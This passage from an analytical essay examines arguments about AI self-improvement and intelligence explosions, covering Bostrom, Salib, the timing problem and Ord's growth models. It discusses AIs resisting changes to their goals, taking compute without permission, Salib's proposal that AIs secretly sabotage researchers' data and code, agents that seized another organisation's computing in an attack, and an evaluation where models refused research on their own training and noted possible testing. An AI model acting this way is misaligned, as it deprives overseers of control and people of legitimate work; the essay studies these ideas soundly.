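Even useful intelligence takes time and effort to acquire and may need more storage and processing. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent's final goal might also involve not knowing certain facts.

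These limits probably apply to most AI systems in use today, which have fairly narrow tasks and can consult other software. They matter less to an agent that is more capable than any person or system it could consult.

### The prospect of becoming the first superintelligence

Bostrom argues that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it had fairly unbounded final goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first might give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. It could then shape the future of Earth-originating life, and use any resources it could reach in space, according to its own preferences.

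Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make a million with its present abilities, or it can try to become superintelligent, with a 1 percent chance of making a trillion and a 99 percent chance of making none. The attempt would yield 10 billion paperclips on average, so the agent tries. Another agent wants exactly one million paperclips and already has a 99.9 percent chance of making them. More intelligence could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would not accept even a 1 percent risk that people would notice its attempt and shut it down before it had finished.

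Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips, which keeps acquiring resources after it has almost certainly succeeded, doesn't contradict this. It continues only because doing so risks nothing it values, whereas trying to become superintelligent could endanger its whole goal.

Being first is also worth less if rivals can catch up, or if each improvement takes so long that people have time to respond. The agent's motive to improve itself in the special case therefore depends partly on how fast it expects to improve, so it is circular to treat a strong motive as evidence that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

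### A motive without a speed

An agent has reason to keep improving itself only while the next gain is worth more than the time and other resources it takes. Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours left needs ten hours for each round of improvement, and each round brings half the percentage gain of the last. The first three rounds, with gains of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percent, each add more than ten hours' worth of work. The fourth would add about 0.6 percent to the output of the remaining 960 hours, which is worth about six hours of work, so the agent stops. Its output per hour is now about 9 percent higher than when it started, and its goal has not changed.

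*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* makes the general point that a perfectly rational agent might do better to use the intelligence it has if the computing and time needed for more vastly outweigh the benefit. It could also put its resources into something else, such as more efficient sensors.

If the gains do not shrink, the agent may always have a reason to keep improving itself, but it could still improve slowly. The pace depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes. If each generation brings a 10 percent gain, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That would be less than a year at one generation a week and almost five centuries at one every ten years, though the agent could have the same goal and the same reason to improve in both cases.

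*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, separates the two claims in his argument. The first, which follows from the convergence thesis, is that any intelligent system will have or develop the instrumental goal of increasing its own intelligence. The second is that its efforts will lead to rapidly accelerating gains if "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is low enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also treats self-improvement as an instrumental goal of almost any AI with general abilities, but says an explosion may follow if the pace of improvement increases. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* objects to the assumptions about growth, and a reader could agree with him while accepting that AI systems would have self-improvement as a goal.

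### Motivational defeaters

Chalmers describes obstacles to an intelligence explosion that he calls defeaters, which can be situational, such as a war, or motivational. A motivational defeater is a lack of interest in creating a more intelligent system, or a decision not to create one. It can arise at any stage, whether among people who could build human-level AI or in an advanced AI that could build a successor. Chalmers also includes active prevention, for example by legal or military means, though he doubts it would work indefinitely.

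*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes the objection that an AI would have no incentive to improve itself unless someone gave it that desire. A defender of the convergence thesis replies that the incentive comes from the goals the AI already has. This is a good reply when the AI has a lot left to do and can improve itself with few resources.

Other motivational defeaters remain. A government could close a data center, or an AI could recognize that greater intelligence would be useful but decide that creating a more intelligent successor was too dangerous. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. An AI that refused on those grounds would be reasoning about means and ends, as Bostrom expects, but would reach the opposite conclusion.

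Someone who expects an explosion might respond that one willing system is enough. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if the first AI more intelligent than humans greatly values creating even more intelligent ones. But if other AIs of that kind already exist, they might be able to stop a willing system. The first system's desires therefore matter most, and a claim about many possible agents is only indirect evidence of them. Such a claim also depends on which agents one considers, since Gallow found no bias towards cognitive enhancement when he sampled desires at random.

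### Wanted and assigned self-improvement

An AI can take part in an intelligence explosion without wanting greater intelligence, because developers can assign it the work. For example, an engineer might ask an AI to write the code that will train its successor, and the AI may have no goal beyond finishing that task. If the successor is better at writing training code, the engineer can then ask it to write the code for the next system, starting a cycle of improvement.

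Omohundro said in his 2007 talk that at least five companies and research groups were pursuing something like the self-improving systems he described. *AI Risk Skepticism* warns that a person or group might intentionally build recursive self-improvement into an AI. Salib points out that people might create superintelligent AI without help from AI.

When companies assign AI systems research on improving AI, the motives of the companies, their investors and their governments matter most to whether an explosion happens. Evidence that the systems have no interest in improving themselves would not show that an explosion is unlikely. It would still be good news for anyone trying to stop one, because a system with no such interest would have less reason to resist if its developers cancelled the project.

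Assigned work can also give an AI a reason to improve itself. For example, an AI assigned to make the next model more capable might rewrite its own tools, or take computing power without permission, because this would help it do the job better. If the developers cancel the job, an AI whose final goal is to do whatever they currently ask has a reason to stop, but one whose final goal is for the next model to be as capable as possible has a reason to carry on.

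## Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

A change that makes an agent more intelligent may also change what it wants, so two of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, improving one's intelligence and preserving one's goals, can conflict. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to become better at making them, but also a reason to avoid any change that might leave it wanting something else. Whether it would go ahead depends on how likely the change is to alter its goals and how well it expects to achieve its current goals without the change.

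### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to work towards them in the future if it still has them then. Suppose an AI wants to protect a forest for the next hundred years, and an engineer offers to make it want to protect a parking lot instead. The AI would be satisfied with the parking lot after the change, but it has to decide while it still cares about the forest. It declines because, if it accepted, it would stop protecting the forest.

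The argument applies only to final goals. If the AI has been buying fire engines and learns that the real danger to the forest is a beetle, it should drop the instrumental goal of owning fire engines.

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival for software agents. Programs that can copy themselves, swap memories and download skills may have no lasting body or personality to preserve. He suggests that it might be best to tell such agents apart by their final goals. Keeping those goals would then be a large part of their survival.

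He also lists four reasons an agent might change its final goals on purpose. The first is social signaling. If others can see an agent's goals but do not trust it to keep a bargain, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Second, people or other agents may have preferences about its goals, and it may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Third, an agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Fourth, if part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part.

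People often let their goals drift because they are unsure what those goals are, but Bostrom points out that they sometimes knowingly choose to change them. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if she doesn't particularly like children now. This may not be a real exception, because she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way.

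Greater intelligence creates a further difficulty, which Bostrom mentions only in a note. An agent that comes to understand the world differently may have to restate its goal in new terms. For example, an AI might be built to keep a village free of "bad air", which people once blamed for malaria. When it learns that mosquitoes spread malaria, it has to decide whether its goal was to prevent bad air or disease. Protecting its code from changes doesn't help, because the same code could refer to either.

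### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goal. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it no longer has that goal to pursue.

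A discussion on the online forum LessWrong simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She paints all day and does not press the button. The next day she leaves the wall half finished, but by then she no longer wants it to be blue. On this view, she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

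The obvious reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would not get one. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, since you fail only after the goal has stopped being yours. A critic in the discussion answered that irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means, and that Marian does this on the first day, no matter when the failure occurs.

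The critic is right about the kind of agent that most of this literature assumes. Let *U*₀ be the agent's present utility function, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on the functions it will have later, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the future states of the world. There are two ways for it to evaluate a plan:

By its present goal: E[*U*₀(*s*₁) + *U*₀(*s*₂) + …]

By whatever goal it has at the time: E[*U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + …]

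An agent that uses its present goal has a reason to press the button. Participants in the discussion pointed to a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which concludes that such agents resist changes to their goals. Another participant noted that an agent that goes by whatever goal it has at the time would instead want to give itself an extremely easy one.

Southan replied that the argument assumes neither kind of agent. He wrote that keeping a goal is usually useful and can be perfectly rational, and that the paper claims only that AI systems would not be irrational if they abandoned their goals, not that they will. He found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that protect themselves, because people and current AI systems seem to have them. But that is a claim about the agents developers are likely to build, and it would not tell us much about a superintelligence unlike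 anything we know.

### Salib's argument

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the usual argument that a highly capable AI would threaten people, and applies the same reasoning to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable one. He treats talk of an AI's fears or wants as metaphor, since the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had them.

In his simplest example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the computers the paperclip AI runs on, and destroys the paperclip AI when it tries to intervene. The paperclip AI could try to avoid this by giving the new system a copy of its own objective function, the rule that determines what training rewards. But if that rule gives an AI credit only for paperclips it makes itself, the two systems would compete for the same steel.

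Salib argues that even if the two systems instead shared one objective function, so that every paperclip counted for both, this would not be enough, because training can produce a goal that merely correlated with the reward. This is called goal misgeneralization. One example is the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Salib cites a similar case in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, which each required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

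The same thing could happen to the paperclip AI. Its developers rewarded it for making paperclips, which it did by bending metal, and it came to value bending. If it trained a successor with the same objective function, the successor could discover that it can make more paperclips by casting them in molds, earn large rewards and come to value casting. The successor would be better at making paperclips, but the original wants bent metal and would see casting as a waste. The original would try to stop the successor, which would have a reason to attack first, so the original does better not to build it.

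An AI that retrains itself faces the same danger, since the retrained system may have different goals. It also can't easily copy its real goals into a successor. It could find and reuse its objective function, which is a piece of code, but its learned goals are scattered across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody yet knows how to read them. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

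An AI would have one advantage over people in checking whether a proposed successor shares its goals. It could test the successor in millions of situations and judge the results by its own standards, without having to explain those standards to anyone. People can do this only slowly, and they often disagree about the results. But a successor could behave well in every test and still have learned the wrong goal.

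### Which ability comes first

Salib thinks that an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, to recognize that a more capable successor could be a threat, and to align a successor with its own goals. The table gives the six possible orders, with his initial rating of the danger each poses to people.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
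| Improve, recognize, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

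The low danger rating for "recognize, align, improve" is questionable. When this AI becomes able to improve itself, it already knows how to align a successor, so it has no reason to refuse. From then on, it behaves just like the AIs that Salib rates as highly dangerous.

Salib considers "recognize, improve, align" by far the most likely order because he expects AI systems to solve easier problems before harder ones. To recognize the threat, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. He argues that to improve itself deliberately, an AI needs the same understanding and must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning a successor should be harder still. There are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with a particular goal, so an AI looking for a safe improvement would probably find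 many unsafe ones first.

He also points out that most people can follow the argument that advanced AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain why AI might be dangerous, including to other AIs, but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib finds the other orders less worrying than they look. If alignment came before self-improvement, it would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they should then be about to solve alignment. If alignment came before an AI could recognize the danger, it would have to happen without anyone trying. He thinks the most likely explanation would be that capable systems all come to accept the same moral truths.

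The argument about easy alignment is too optimistic. An AI that aligns a successor passes on its own goals, whatever they are. People would be safe only if they had first used the same method to align that AI.

### How sure the AI would have to be

An AI that recognizes the danger might still take the risk. Let *V* be its chance of achieving its goal if it stays as it is, and *W* its chance if it improves and keeps its goals. Let *q* be the chance that its goals survive the improvement, and *c* the cost of improving, in the same units. If a successor with different goals would contribute nothing, the AI should improve itself only if *qW* − *c* is greater than *V*, which means

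*q* > (*V* + *c*) / *W*

Suppose *c* = 0.05 and *W* = 0.95. An AI with a 1 percent chance of success as it is (*V* = 0.01) should go ahead if *q* is more than about 0.06. It would accept a 93 percent risk of losing its goals because its chance of success is already so low. An AI with *V* = 0.90 would need *q* to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so it should refuse however safe the improvement is.

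Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that already expects to succeed. AIs with ambitious goals far beyond their present abilities would be the least cautious about improving themselves, which makes the argument less reassuring than a general reluctance to self-improve would be.

The threshold also falls if a successor with altered goals would still do some of what the original wanted. If such a successor would achieve the original goal with probability *L*, the condition becomes

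*q* > (*V* + *c* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

With *V* = 0.60 and the same *W* and *c*, the AI needs *q* above 0.68 if *L* is 0, but only above 0.33 if *L* is 0.50. In Salib's example, *L* is almost 0 because an AI that values bending gets nothing from cast paperclips. An AI that wanted the world to have enough paperclips would lose much less.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives another reason to doubt that an AI would refuse to improve itself. It predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, and that they will correct whatever they regard as flaws, which could include some of their goals. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection to remove it and calculate the value of information instead. An AI whose goals conflict with one another may not see every change to them as a loss, so it has less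 to protect than the paperclip AI does.

### Drift over many generations

An intelligence explosion would take many rounds of improvement, and even a small chance of losing the original goals in each round adds up. In a story in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an AI called Lumen has to look after a line of successors. Lumen finds in simulations that modest drift in values, multiplied across generations, can lead to outcomes people did not intend.

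If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on its goals, independently of the others, the goals have about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten generations. They have about an 8 percent chance of surviving 49 generations, the number needed for a hundredfold increase in intelligence at 10 percent per generation. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping its goals over ten generations, an AI would need about a 99.5 percent chance of passing them on in each one.

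These figures assume that a lost goal never comes back. That is reasonable if the changed system takes control, because it then has a reason to protect its new goals. If an unchanged copy of the original stays in charge and can replace a successor that has drifted, the errors need not accumulate. But the copy would have to supervise systems that exceed its own abilities by a growing margin.

The original AI also doesn't have to commit to ten generations. Suppose the AI with a 1 percent chance of success takes the risk, keeps its goals and now has a 95 percent chance. Another improvement at the same cost of 0.05 would require *q* to be at least 1 even if it made success certain, so the AI should stop. An AI with a goal it can nearly complete might therefore improve itself once and then become cautious, while an AI that always wants more paperclips might never reach that point.

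There is little evidence about how well real systems would pass on their goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the mathematical results on goal preservation as conditional and concerned with idealized agents. Other researchers have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate. According to the survey, researchers don't yet know whether authorized goals and limits would persist as systems based on large language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement. The survey adds that a revised method might relax the criteria for accepting the next change, so any guarantee has to be checked again.

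Researchers have begun to measure drift over short sequences. *SAHOO* (2026) introduces a Goal Drift Index, which combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution to detect when a self-improving system is moving away from its intended behavior. In tests on three types of benchmark task, quality improved consistently while alignment stayed stable. These results suggest that developers can control some kinds of drift, at least in benchmark tasks. They are weaker evidence about final goals, which could change even if a system's vocabulary and style stayed the same.

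### Improvements that might leave goals alone

An AI worried about preserving its goals could look for safer ways to improve. It might make one small change to a copy of itself, test the copy and continue only if nothing had gone wrong. But small changes must be very safe to be worth making. Suppose an improvement raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.62 and has a cost of 0.001. The AI should make it only if *q* is above 0.97. Changes such as adding a calculator or correcting an error in a search program would easily be safe enough, but retraining the whole system might not be, even for a slight improvement.

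Salib sees two problems with faster hardware, which looks safer because the same program can run on a better computer. First, an AI might have to take many complicated steps in the physical world to get it, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and people would have a better chance of noticing. Second, he thinks great speed could itself produce new goals. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would find the outside world extremely slow, and would probably come to live very differently from the person it was based on.

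This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument. An AI can run faster by using more of the computers that already exist, and during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained the use of another organization's rented computing space. Running faster also doesn't change what a system has learned. Its goals might change if it kept learning while it ran, but the same is true of a slow system.

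Salib gives two reasons not to rely on copies, even though they would start with the same goals as the original. First, large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways their members did not intend. Second, a goal may refer to the AI that has it. If the original wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy wants to maximize the metal that it bends itself, so they compete. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, rather than for what anyone does.

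The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this expectation poorly. They were mostly copies of one model, yet some gave up their own prospects to help others, perhaps because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Training therefore does not necessarily lead copies of a model to compete with each other.

Salib acknowledges in a note that if people ran millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, the AIs could together simulate superintelligence. An AI that could arrange this for itself would gain a great deal of capability without retraining anything. Copying is therefore probably the best answer to his argument, although it doesn't produce an intelligence explosion by itself. A million copies can do much more work, but to continue self-improvement they have to design better systems, and then they again face the problem Salib describes.

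### Aligned successors, rivals and developers

The reluctance would also end if an AI learned to align its successors, and how soon that happened might depend on its goals. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could check a successor's work by counting, while one that shared people's complicated and sometimes conflicting values would find it much harder to tell whether a successor had them too. If so, the risk of losing its goals would restrain an AI with good values for longer than one with a simple and dangerous goal. Salib's point about scattered parameters limits this difference, since even a simple goal may be difficult to find inside a trained system.

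Competition could make an AI improve itself before it was ready. Suppose an AI with a 90 percent chance of success learns that a rival with other goals has a two-in-three chance of taking over and leaving it no chance of success. Its *V* falls to 0.30, and the *q* it needs falls from an impossible level to 0.37. Salib compares this with the race among AI companies, who keep going partly because they expect their competitors to.

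He thinks AIs might cooperate better than companies do. They could show one another their code to prove what they intend, and an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could infer the copy's plans from its own. There might also be only a few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, and small groups agree more easily. He adds that the situation may have two stable outcomes, one in which everybody builds more capable AI and one in which nobody does. That would make restraint easier than in a race where each competitor does better by continuing, no matter what the others do.

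Sharing code would help less than it seems, as Salib partly recognizes in a note, because the other AI would have to understand what it was shown. If learned goals are too obscure for an AI to copy into a successor, they are probably too obscure for a rival to check. His case for cooperation therefore depends more on the number of AIs and on copies recognizing each other.

People are a larger problem for his argument, because they can keep improving AI whatever the AIs prefer. Salib suggests that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs could save humanity from building superintelligence. But AIs that secretly sabotaged their developers' work would already be out of human control.

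The UK government's AI Security Institute has looked for this kind of behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 to act as research assistants inside an AI company. Some tasks involved making an AI less inclined to preserve itself or changing its values, and sometimes that AI was the model doing the work. A model could sabotage the research by doing it badly.

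The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some cases, but the ones people reviewed were all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse openly, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training or deployment.

Souly and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to the purpose of the research, and the models described the work they refused as inappropriate or concerning. Although a model that refuses to help train itself looks like Salib's reluctant AI, these models may have been applying what they had learned about acceptable research rather than protecting their goals. The absence of sabotage is also uncertain evidence. In 36.3 percent of cases where it reasoned before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 17.1 percent for the early Opus 4.5. A model might also sabotage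 research only when it was very confident that nobody would notice.

### The predicted plateau

In 2024, Salib predicted that progress would stop for a time once AI systems reached roughly the level of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". He expected the systems to understand the danger of improving themselves and to wait until they had solved alignment. This would give people time to solve it first.

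By October 2026 there was no sign of this plateau. AI systems had kept improving, and companies were using them to develop the next generation. This does not refute the prediction, because Salib made it conditional on the AIs having a say, and they do not decide whether the work continues. It is also debatable whether any system could yet do every cognitive task as well as an average person, which is the level he meant.

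The abilities have so far appeared in much the order he expected. Language models could explain the danger of a more capable successor before they could do much to build one, and alignment remains unsolved as they become better at AI research. But the pause he expected has not happened, so being able to explain the danger is evidently not enough to make a system refuse the work.

Some AI systems may have little to lose from a successor with different goals. An AI that only wants to finish today's experiment will have succeeded or failed before the next model exists. Salib's argument applies only to an AI that has goals extending beyond its own replacement and improves itself to pursue them. He excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI, although he calls them a serious danger.

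If a model refuses to help train its successor, developers can retrain it or give the job to another model. As AI becomes more useful for AI research, they have a stronger incentive to do so, and a reluctant system is less likely to remain in a position to slow progress.

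## How fast self-improvement could run

If developers keep using AI to build better AI, whatever the systems would prefer, the pace of improvement depends on how much each generation helps with the next and how long each generation takes. Most models of an intelligence explosion focus on how much each generation helps. Ord argued in August 2026 that generation time has been neglected, and that it determines whether growth could ever run away to infinity.

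### The growth equation

Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's capability. A common starting point is the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly that rate depends on current capability. If *r* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential, as with compound interest. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

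Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. For *r* = 1.2 the solution is *A* = (1 − 0.2*t*)^(−5), and for *r* = 0.8 it is *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5, with *t* in years.

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart, so a short run of noisy measurements would not be enough to estimate *r*. After five years one system is 32 times as capable as at the start, and another has passed every finite level.

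Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation must stop describing reality by the date at which it gives an infinite value. It could still describe a long stretch of growth before then, just as exponential growth describes a new population of animals until it runs short of food.

### Why *r* might be above or below 1

Several recent models derive *r* from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, progress depends on the number of researchers *L* and on how much they have already discovered:

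d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 62 percent. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises.

To apply this to AI, researchers let *A* stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power, or compute. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is the compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*. Putting *L* = *C* × *A* into Jones's equation gives

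d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, so *r* is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, *r* is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and growth accelerates only if the extra workers more than make up for the harder problems.

Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labor, because the model adds researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But the model assumes that AI can do every part of the research.

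### How long each generation takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, although real improvements come in steps. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method would take decades, and that improving the main stage of a model's training would take months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But Ord expects improvements to the scaffold to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same.

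The mathematics changes if improvement comes in discrete steps. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If instead there is one generation a year and each adds the square of the current value, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations have passed.

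Ord proves that growth in steps has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, even over infinitely many generations.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

Intelligence can grow to infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time and their gains add up without limit. A finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity, and an infinite number of gains might still approach a ceiling. If generation times shrink too slowly, extra growth in each generation cannot make up for it.

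Ray Solomonoff's model of 1985 meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at that point.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, and leave the computers 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling takes three months. The computers are 32 times as fast after four years, 512 times after five and more than 500 million times after ten. This limit removes the singularity, but speed still comes to increase 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year when the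 process began.

Generation times can also shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If the generations last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 generations to pass ten years. If generation *n* lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years. A singularity is then possible at that date even if generation *n* adds only 1/*n* to capability, which would rise from 1 to only about 11 in the first ten years. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much it would change within a human lifetime.

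### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

Suppose a measure of capability, *A*, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage would stay the same. Ord shows that if the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. *A* would therefore be finite at every date, although the simple growth equation would imply a singularity.

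Even a continuous model can behave like this. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log(*A*), *A* grows doubly exponentially but never reaches infinity. Ord finds this form plausible if, for example, *A* is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of *A*.

He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI shortened the time between generations, then settle into very fast exponential growth once that time could fall no further. It would eventually level off, perhaps at a limit on intelligence itself, or perhaps much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a shortage of training data. A system at the end of an intelligence explosion might therefore be nothing like a perfect reasoner.

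Whether capability grows faster than exponentially can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

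Some measures of AI ability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. A model that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

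Ord does not consider slower growth safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

### An explosion in software alone

The best-known case for a fast explosion concerns software. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research and development (R&D) could start a runaway feedback loop even without additional chips. Based on evidence about how quickly research has improved AI algorithms, they think the loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that *r* in the growth equation could be above 1.

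*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers two further obstacles. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often needs a lot of compute. The paper argues that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so each generation could take less time than the one before.

This is a good reply to the claim that training must always take as long as it does now. It doesn't show that training time could approach zero, and Ord expects it to reach a limit. But Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't require training time to approach zero. If training fell from several months to a few weeks, progress could be much faster than today without a singularity.

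In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model the next stage in more detail, including the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. They acknowledge that both papers rely heavily on the same estimates, from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their results are not independent confirmation.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

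Thorstad disputes the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that AI agents will improve themselves and soon exceed average human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. Ord's theorem does not refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not involve an infinite value.

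This is a strong objection to arguments like Good's, which infer an explosion from the ability to design a better machine. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, and showing that the first few gains are possible does little to establish that the later ones are too.

Evidence from other industries also supports his caution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where adding 1 percent to the stock of ideas raises the rate of discovery by well under 1 percent. Steady growth therefore needs more and more research. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms reach a similar conclusion when they leave out help from AI.

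The best answer to Thorstad is that AI research might differ from research on products like tractors because AI can do the research. A better AI may help design the next one. This is a reason growth might accelerate, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to make that happen.

### Measuring the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, a stricter meaning than usual. They try to answer the question with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed.

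In their basic model, better algorithms affect later progress through two feedback loops. Existing discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvements. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths add up to more than 1. For efficiency alone, this total is the *r* of the growth equation.

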